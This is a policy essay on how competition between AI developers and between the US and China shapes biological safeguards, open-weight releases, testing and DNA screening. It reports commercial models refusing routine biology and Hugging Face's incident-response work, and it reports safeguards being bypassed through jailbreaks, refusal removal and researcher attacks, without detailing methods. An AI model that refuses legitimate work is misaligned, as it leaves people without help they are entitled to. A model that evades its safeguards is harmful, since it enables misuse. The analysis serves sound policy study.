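The best-documented case of a user abandoning restricted models comes from cybersecurity. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to help detect the intrusion. Its security team then had to analyse large volumes of real attack commands to find out what the attackers had done.

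The team first sent this material to leading models through their developers' commercial services, which blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that the models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Fortune, 2026). It didn't name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Hugging Face as saying this also kept the attackers' data in-house.

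Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to defend itself against an attack by an American model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, treats the episode as a sign of how entangled the two countries' AI industries are. For safeguards, it matters more that GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job, so Hugging Face lost little by switching. The company also had no time to ask for an exemption.

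No comparable switch is publicly known in biology. The closest example is a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The user who posted it, who writes about scientists in Brazil and other countries with few laboratory resources, had run into refusals of routine biology tasks for over a year and was "seriously considering" cancelling a subscription. This is weak evidence of lost business, since it comes from one customer who had not yet cancelled.

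Anthropic's revenue doesn't show a large loss from biological safeguards either. Revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, when Fable 5 was blocking most professional biology, but thezvi attributes the slowdown to the quality of Anthropic's other models, Fable's data retention rules and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and doesn't mention biology.

Biologists may have stayed with Anthropic because they had no better alternative. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. If so, legitimate biologists can't get those capabilities elsewhere either. The fallback also helps keep customers, because a biologist whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer from another Anthropic model.

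### Precautions in the middle of the race

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, along with expert red-teaming, virology questions and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic applied the stronger protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave meaningful uplift, even though the results didn't prove that the model was dangerous.

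OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated the system as High capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework and added the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

These decisions are the best evidence that competition does not simply lead developers to drop safeguards. Both companies could have cited the lack of proof and released their models without the extra protection. OpenAI added its safeguards three months after its testers complained to the Financial Times that they had only days to evaluate models, so a company can rush its tests and strengthen its safeguards in the same year.

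Time pressure may even make developers more likely to add safeguards. A company that has already built a classifier can switch it on at launch without waiting for a laboratory trial to show whether the model is dangerous. As classifiers get cheaper and tests stay slow, a developer in a race has more reason to add the protection without settling that question first. This applies only to safeguards that are ready in time, and it doesn't show how much protection the same companies would have added without rivals.

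Anthropic has continued this practice with its newer models. In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, its label for the ability to give meaningful help with known chemical or biological weapons. In September, it put Opus 5.5 in the same category and expanded the safeguards.

Anthropic's judgements about CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, deserve more scrutiny. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted for trusted partners, had not crossed the threshold, but that this was less clear than for earlier models. *Review of the CB risk determination* criticises the corresponding decision on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had given outside testers a near-final version of that model to check for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. The review argues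 that outsiders should assess this risk too, because Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence and had become less confident in its conclusion.

Anthropic added protections in 2025 because of doubt about the lower threshold, but left its classification unchanged in 2026 despite doubt about the higher one. A few people make such decisions on ambiguous evidence, so the influence of competitive pressure would be hard to detect. The immediate consequences of leaving the classification unchanged are probably small, since Fable 5 already blocks virology and molecular design and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. They would grow if Anthropic opened either model to more people.

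Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are spending more on biology. OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, which summarises a Financial Times report of September 2026, describes all three as stepping up their biological testing, access controls and other safeguards. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) reports that an AI safety expert expected biology to have a moment like the one in cybersecurity when Mythos turned out to be able to find weaknesses in most software. The extra effort may not be enough, and the Financial Times report concerns only three developers, but all three were adding protection while their models were only weeks apart.

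### What a developer stands to lose

Anthropic gave its own reasons for caution in its October 2026 prospectus. It warned investors that people could sue it over harm from its models, and that misuse in biology could do more damage than the cyberattacks criminals have already carried out with AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

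A company that can't insure against a disaster has to count it as a possible loss of everything it owns. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. At that value, a safeguard that removes a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of the company being destroyed would be worth about $100 million a year to its owners. An efficient classifier could cost about as much. Anthropic spent more than $7.3 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, and 1% of a year's spending at that rate is nearly $150 million, though only the computing that serves customers needs a classifier. For a start-up worth $1 billion, the same safeguard would be worth $100,000 a year.

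Liability therefore gives the richest developers the most reason for care. But owners can't lose more than their company is worth, and a pandemic could cost many times $1 trillion, so even the owners of a $1 trillion developer would ignore most of the harm.

Regulators can act faster than courts when a safeguard fails. In June 2026, US restrictions interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The technology news site DIGIT reported that, according to Anthropic, the restrictions came after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The case concerned cybersecurity, but regulators could also take a product off the market because its biological safeguards failed, and that would cost the developer more than safeguards that annoy customers.

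A company's reputation also depends on what its rivals do. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the entire industry. This gives each developer a reason to want safeguards on everyone's models and to share the cost of research, but less reason to pay for its own safeguards, because it would still suffer if a rival's model caused a disaster. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warns that other developers may not adopt similar measures and that its own can't make up for that.

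A prospectus is an imperfect guide to a company's motives, because companies list even unlikely risks so that investors can't later claim they were misled. thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company. If so, the filing understates how much of Anthropic's caution comes from conviction.

### Letting verified biologists back in

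Developers win back customers lost to safeguards mainly through trusted access. The company checks who a researcher is and where they work, then gives them a version of the model that refuses fewer requests. In May 2025, Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers after manually vetting whether their organisations were legitimate and how well they protected information. It has since turned this into the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with less restrictive biology safeguards.

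Developers have an obvious commercial motive to offer trusted access to verified customers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presents experiments in a field where the company hopes its models will be valuable, but the classifier on Fable 5 keeps unverified customers from using that model for molecular design. Large drug companies are attractive customers and easy to verify. Trusted access lets a developer sell to them without offering the same answers to everyone, so the developer has less reason to loosen the public model's safeguards.

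The programme was still invite-only in September 2026, according to a blog post by IntuitionLabs, a firm that sells AI services to the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that researchers can now apply. Independent scientists and small universities in poorer countries will probably find it harder to prove their credentials than companies with legal departments.

Verification also replaces one risk with another, because a qualified researcher with a respectable employer could still misuse what the model provides. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic's checks on customers vary with the channel they use to access the model. Competition could therefore weaken biological safeguards, even with unchanged classifiers, if developers began to approve researchers on weaker evidence to win their business. No public evidence so far indicates that developers have done this.

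### Do safety warnings protect market share?

Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* sets out some critics' argument that American companies warn about danger partly because the warnings are good for business. Chinese open-weight models are cheaper than the best American models and only months behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, have both warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the industry's appeals for a slower pace "very suspicious". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears that the companies will form "a safety cartel".

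Rules requiring classifiers and customer checks would suit companies that sell access to models on their own servers, since a developer that gives away its weights can't verify who uses them. Loke and von Thun both believe the companies' fears are genuine, though also convenient. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, thinks models with their refusals removed pose a real danger, whatever the American companies gain by pointing it out.

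Safeguards can also hold back competitors directly. Silicon Canals reported that when Fable 5 restricted work on advanced AI, Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that this widened the gap between independent researchers and Anthropic, whose own staff had no such limit. Anthropic apologised for hiding the restriction but defended its purpose, telling Fortune (2026) that the restriction avoided "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms."

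The suspicion fits that restriction better than the biological ones. Anthropic kept its best public model out of a market it badly wanted by blocking biology, and it gained no business in return. A company that only wanted to frighten governments about Chinese models could have issued the warnings and still served biologists. Its lobbying is more open to suspicion, because a rule against open-weight biology models would cost Anthropic nothing and remove some competitors. Even so, policymakers would do better to ask independent testers whether the danger is real than to judge it by who benefits.

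Commercial interest can also discourage caution. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason companies kept pushing ahead with technology they considered dangerous, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

### Why biology may be easier to protect

Biology is a small part of what most customers want from a frontier model, so Anthropic could block almost all of it and still sell Fable 5 to programmers and office workers. It couldn't have blocked cybersecurity as broadly, because finding and fixing weaknesses in a program takes much the same skills as ordinary coding, which is central to its business.

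Defenders also need help with cyberattacks sooner than they need help with biology. Hugging Face had to understand an attack within days, and every refusal by a model helped the intruder. A vaccine team also loses time when a model refuses, but its project takes months or years, so it can usually wait for a company to verify it. Developers have also agreed for years that biological weapons belong in their safety policies, so it would be awkward for any of them to be seen dropping the protection.

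These advantages would shrink if a competitor offered the same biological ability without safeguards. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and would be ruined by a disaster traced to its model. With invented figures, its yearly calculation might look like this:

| | No unguarded rival | Equally capable unguarded rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ruin without safeguards | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Chance of ruin with safeguards | 0.02% | 0.004% |
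| Value of safeguards to the owners | $400 million | $80 million |
| Biology sales lost to safeguards | $100 million | $200 million |

The safeguards prevent the same share of disasters in both columns. But when the rival is on the market, most attackers use its model instead, so the developer's safeguards protect it from less harm. Legitimate biologists can also switch to the rival's model, which adds to the developer's lost sales. As a result, safeguards that earned the owners $300 million without the rival cost them $120 million with it. The safeguards would be worth keeping again if a trusted-access programme cut the lost sales to $50 million, and might be if a regulator required them.

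The calculation leaves out developers' principles, the law and how a jury would view a company that had switched off a working safeguard. Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do, while OpenAI may lower its requirements under certain conditions. But developers already compare themselves with rivals when a safeguard fails. After the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's protections, Anthropic pointed out that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities.

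## Open-weight release as a way to compete

A competing model without safeguards would most likely be open-weight, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 have come mostly from Chinese companies, which are months behind the leading American developers and earn far less. Publishing the weights helps these companies compete, but it gives up most of the protections that American developers have built since 2025.

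### Why a developer that is behind gives its model away

Few customers will pay much for the second-best model. If its developer gives away the weights, customers pay only for the computers that run the model, and they can adapt it and keep their data in-house. The developer gains users who might otherwise have gone to an American company. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Roughly 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face are also built on Chinese models, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

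A trailing developer has little income to lose by releasing its model's weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Z.ai's revenue for 2025 at $105 million. Investors valued the company at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion when it went public in January. That is more than 600 times its 2025 revenue, so the valuation depended on expected growth. A free model that programmers everywhere use may support those expectations better than a closed one with few customers. CAISI doesn't explain the rise in value, so this motive is plausible but undocumented.

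Chinese companies also copy each other. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025) reports that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly credit DeepSeek's example for their own open releases. Nearly every notable Chinese model of that year was open. Once several good models are free, a Chinese company with a closed model has to persuade customers to pay when they can get something nearly as good for free.

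The Chinese government encourages openness too. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to seize a historic opportunity to encourage open source, The Wire China reported. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang interprets part of the speech as an appeal to developing countries, where China competes with the United States for influence. Free models suit this appeal because few of these countries can afford to train their own.

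Most of these reasons would weaken if a Chinese developer took the lead, because it could then charge for its best model. The Wire China suggests that Beijing may need limits on open release as well.

### What remains after a download

A downloaded model comes without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and account checks, and users can undo its refusal training. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced models from which people have deliberately removed every safeguard. Someone who wants a model without safeguards may therefore not need to modify one themselves.

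Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured the biochemical and hacking abilities of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with and without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards substantially increased dangerous abilities in both the American and the Chinese models, and the increase was larger in larger models. If that pattern continues, refusal training will hide more dangerous ability with each generation of open models.

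### Taking the biology out before training

Filtering the training data is more durable because a model can't reveal what it never learned. In the main experiment on this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers built a filter with two stages. A word list picked out documents with at least two terms linked to dangerous biology, and a small classifier could then restore the harmless ones. In the main phase of training, the researchers removed everything the list caught (8.4% of documents). In a shorter final phase, they compared removing everything the list caught (9.4%) with removing only the documents the classifier didn't restore (5.0%). The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

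O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

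They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. Attackers can usually undo other protections within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models held up throughout. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous material:

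| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on dangerous biology | Holds up well | Fails much sooner |
| Further training on ordinary text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Relevant passage supplied with the question | Fails | Holds |
| Further training and a supplied passage together | Fails | Fails |

The result for ordinary text matters because companies often adapt open models to their own documents. If a model's biological safeguard relies on circuit breaking, they could remove it by accident.

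A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may need little help from a model. This argument works well for questions with a one-line answer, but less well for a capable model that could read dozens of papers and work out which method suits a beginner.

The experiment also used much smaller models than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many. A model that size might infer the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, so the experiment can't show how filtering would fare against a well-funded team. The questions tested only recall of facts.

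Filtering may hurt some users more than the tests suggest. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of ordinary biology with high-school and college questions, which can't measure what a vaccine researcher would lose. They also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the models harder to retrain, but this often raised the models' scores on questions about dangerous biology.

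Several frontier developers have said that they filter their training data. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper, none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Filtering is the most promising biological safeguard for an open model, but the public evidence for it comes from small models.

### Comparing Chinese and American models

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, but GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web.

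CAISI tested the same model and did find some refusals. It asked several models sensitive biological questions, with and without publicly known jailbreaks, and measured how often each model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

Both results can be right, because the two organisations set different tasks. CAISI found a similar difference in hacking tests, where GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten longer tasks that involved building an exploit. A model may refuse an openly malicious question and still help with a project that has no stated harmful purpose.

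CAISI's comparison doesn't isolate how well each company trained its model to refuse, because it tested the American models as the public gets them:

| | American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model ran | On the developer's commercial service | On CAISI's own servers |
| Refusal training | On | On |
| Separate classifiers | On, if the developer uses them | None |

This comparison fairly reflects what a user encounters in each case, but some of the difference comes from open release itself. GLM-5.2 might refuse more requests on Z.ai's own service, which CAISI didn't test. CAISI also left the model's refusal training in place and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. The tests measured whether models answered, without checking whether the answers were correct.

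An earlier CAISI evaluation, from September 2025, found a wider gap for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, the most resistant DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures cover harmful requests in general, so they are only indirect evidence about biology.

Outside testers also got past the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi models in 2026, according to Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Nemotron 3 Ultra, from the American company Nvidia, too held up less well than Claude Opus 4.8. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned the study, which tested safety broadly rather than biology in particular. Still, the Nvidia result suggests that weak protection is associated with open models, not only Chinese ones.

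The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm could match a published safety result to 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control.

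These percentages may make Chinese developers look somewhat worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, when no company's models could have helped much with a weapon, and SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for American companies. SemiAnalysis also counted only published results, and companies may test in private. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests, which implies that they do at least some testing. The lack of published biological test results for Chinese frontier models is harder to excuse, since American developers publish such results for many of theirs.

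### Is rivalry the reason?

A Chinese company that releases a model with weak biological protection has decided both to publish the weights and to do little about biological misuse beforehand. Competition is a good explanation for the decision to publish. Chinese executives say they followed DeepSeek, and open release attracts users to companies that couldn't win them with a closed model.

Competition is only one of several explanations for the second decision. Chinese companies have less money and probably fewer safety staff. Z.ai's 2025 revenue would have paid for only a few days of Anthropic's computing at its 2026 rate. Biological red-teaming needs specialists whom a small company may struggle to hire. But a lack of money is a weak reason to skip a data filter if the filter costs as little on a large model as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment.

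Chinese companies also test mainly for harms other than biological ones. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that developers must run and submit a battery of tests before release, and that the overwhelming majority of this work concerns political and social content. A company that can organise those tests could also organise biological ones, but it has less reason to if no regulator asks for them.

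Or the developers may not believe their models are dangerous yet. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 gives this some support, because a Chinese developer in a close race accepted a delay once it saw a danger. The company judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time for safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

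By one account, the two-week delay achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that researchers at Anthropic, a competitor, still found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass. Two weeks would also be far too short for a laboratory trial in biology.

Competition could still discourage developers from filtering dangerous biology out of their training data. Open models win users partly through benchmark scores, and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a test of graduate-level science, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. A developer might fear that removing 8% of its training documents would lower such scores by a few points. No company is publicly known to have rejected a filter for that reason.

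In the December 2025 safety index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, every Chinese company got a D, but no company, American or otherwise, scored above C. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the reviewers praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no public safety framework, so outsiders can't tell when any of them would consider a model's biological abilities too dangerous to release.

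### An American answer to Chinese open models

OpenAI's gpt-oss shows that competition can lead a developer to release a model's weights without cutting back on biological testing. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models, its first open language models since 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the prospect of a world built mostly on Chinese open models had been a factor in the decision. A month before the release, he had postponed it for more safety tests, noting that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back.

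OpenAI filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data. Its researchers then trained the larger open-weight model to be as capable as they could make it at dangerous biology, to see what a well-resourced attacker might achieve. Even this version did worse than o3, OpenAI's best closed reasoning model a few months earlier, and didn't reach the High threshold in the company's safety policy. It was slightly better at biology than existing open models, several of them Chinese.

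This is the right kind of test for an open model, because it measures what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals. OpenAI ran it while responding to a rival's releases. But caution was easier for the company because gpt-oss was weaker than the models it sold, and the delay cost it little revenue. We can't tell from this case what OpenAI would have done if the test had had the opposite result, or if its income had depended on open models as a Chinese company's reputation does.

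OpenAI's comparison with existing open models is an argument from marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what those models already pose. If Chinese developers publish stronger models without tests like OpenAI's, the same argument will make stronger American releases look acceptable too.

### What an unguarded model does to everyone else's safeguards

Suppose closed American models gain a dangerous biological capability in January, and their developers block it with classifiers. If a Chinese developer releases the weights of an equally capable model in July, the American safeguards will have delayed a determined attacker by six months.

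A six-month head start over open models can help defenders a lot in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders first, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a comparable open model was released. Defenders can patch a program in days, but developing a vaccine or getting DNA suppliers to screen every order usually takes far longer, so the same head start protects less in biology.

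Even after July, the American safeguards would stop some people. Suppose 100 people a year would ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, and 80 of them would give up when it refused. Most of those 80 probably posed little danger. The other 20 would look for an open model, and they are likely to include the most committed and best-trained of the group.

Running the best open models also takes some effort. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips, far more than a home computer has. Cloud companies rent out machines with enough memory, and some offer open models ready to use. A company that hosts a model could add its own classifier and check its customers, which would restore some of the safeguards on people who don't run the model privately.

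It is uncertain how much of this has already happened in biology. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out seven months after Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 protections. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably more capable in general than Opus 4, and users can download it for free and remove its refusals.

Either Anthropic's precaution in 2025 was stricter than the danger required, or the public has been exposed since June 2026 to a risk that American developers thought worth blocking. The laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 supports the first possibility for beginners, because models of that generation gave them little measurable help. The trial doesn't show whether this is also true of GLM-5.2, which is a year newer. A laboratory trial with a current open model, its refusals removed, would help answer this. Its results would be useful for longer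 than those of a trial with a closed model, because the weights will stay in circulation.

### The case for openness

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the United States could stop capable models from spreading by restricting access to its own. He told Hall that once models are freely available, limits on American developers are unlikely to keep attackers elsewhere from getting similar abilities. He also objects to letting only a few companies control the most powerful systems.

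Releasing weights also helps safety research. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. They need no permission to study an open model. Outside testers of closed models depend on the developer for access and may get only four days. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could examine them, and CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers because the model's weights are open.

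Scientists in poorer countries perhaps have the most to gain from open-weight models. A biologist who can't pass an American company's verification or afford its prices can use an open model for ordinary work. Hugging Face also used an open model to analyse an attack on its systems after commercial models refused to help.

Most of these benefits don't depend on the small part of biology that is useful for weapons. A programmer in Kenya or a security researcher in Cambridge would lose nothing if the developer filtered that part out. Virologists would lose something, but a closed model limited to vetted users may suit them better. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release along these lines, in which a developer opens a model as far as its tested risk allows, regardless of commercial pressure.

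Stoica's argument is strongest for abilities that people can already download and much weaker for new ones. The first developer to publish a model with a given biological ability makes that ability available to everyone, and until then every developer that holds back is still protecting the public. A Chinese company could be the first to publish such a model even though it trails the leading American developers, because the companies ahead of it keep their best models closed.

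## How national rivalry shapes government rules on testing and biosecurity

A law requiring every developer to test for biological dangers before release would stop a careless company from gaining an advantage by rushing. But a government that believes it is racing other countries may fear that such a law would slow its own companies and not foreign ones. Since January 2025, the United States has removed its main reporting requirement for AI developers and kept most of its other arrangements with them voluntary, often citing the need to stay ahead. By late 2026 it had also written stricter rules for biology laboratories and for the companies that sell them synthetic DNA.

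### What Washington removed, and the reasons it gave

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, along with many unrelated orders. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) justified all the revocations together, on the grounds that the previous administration had embedded "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" throughout the government. Its examples concern diversity programmes and the border, and none mentions China.

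Three days later, Trump signed an order on AI alone, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It objected to policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It told agencies to identify actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. The White House's fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), describes the duties under Biden's order as "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership. It also says the new order revoked Biden's, but the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) dates the revocation to 20 January.

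Neither the order nor the fact sheet mentions China. The word "dominance" implies a competitor, but a government that just disliked regulation could have made the same complaint about burdens, so these texts are weak evidence that a foreign rival caused the change.

The revocation ended a requirement to report tests, but developers continued testing and adding biological safeguards under their own policies. The government lost a way to demand results from companies that would rather not share them.

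In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he kept biosecurity and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" that CAISI would test for under voluntary agreements with developers. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. This has been roughly true for biology, since CAISI tested Chinese and American models on sensitive biological questions in 2026.

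Lutnick didn't name China either, but he told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition. In this case, rivalry led to more government testing, at least of the other side's models.

The Trump administration was most open about the race in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it names China, for example in a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the free-market think tank R Street, describes the aim as winning the race against China and other strategic rivals.

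But the AI Action Plan also has a section on testing frontier models for national security risks and another headed "Invest in Biosecurity". The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* calls the testing provision important and its inclusion critical. The provision has CAISI lead the work with developers and with agencies that have expertise in biological risks. The administration evidently saw no conflict between winning a race and testing whether models could help with biological weapons, as long as developers agreed to take part.

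In December 2025 Trump signed an order to protect AI companies from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime" created by differing state laws, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In March 2026 he proposed a national framework for Congress to pass. The fact sheet describes a further order, signed in June 2026, which calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking skills and a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to the strongest ones. The June order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The fact sheet mentions adversaries and cyberattacks, but not China or biology.

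Even without a licensing system, the government could still act abruptly. In the same month, US restrictions interrupted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Competition with China didn't stop the government from restricting two of the strongest American models, at least for a while.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was voluntary too. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all American companies, and presented it as a way for the industry to "self-police", the Associated Press reported. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Even without a limit on the speed of AI development, an auditor could help with biosecurity, for example by checking whether a company had run the tests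 its own safety policy requires.

Across this record, officials complain more consistently about cost and regulation than about foreign competition, so an administration might have done much the same even without it. Rivalry adds the argument that a burden on an American company helps a Chinese one. That argument has some force against a compulsory test that takes weeks, but little against requiring a company to send the government results it already has.

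### DNA screening: delayed, then tightened

Laboratories can order synthetic DNA online. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and delays or refuses suspicious orders. Because screening doesn't depend on which AI model the customer used, it is one of the few protections that still work when someone has downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards.

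In April 2024, the Biden administration's White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under the same AI order that Trump later revoked. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, laboratories that received life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework.

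On 5 May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace this framework. In June 2026, before the replacement arrived, Senator Ossoff's office wrote to the White House to ask whether it was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). The replacement came 15 months after Trump's deadline (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

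Suppliers also had until 13 October 2026 to start judging sequences by what they do, as well as by how closely they resemble listed pathogens. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the government had still not issued the promised guidance.

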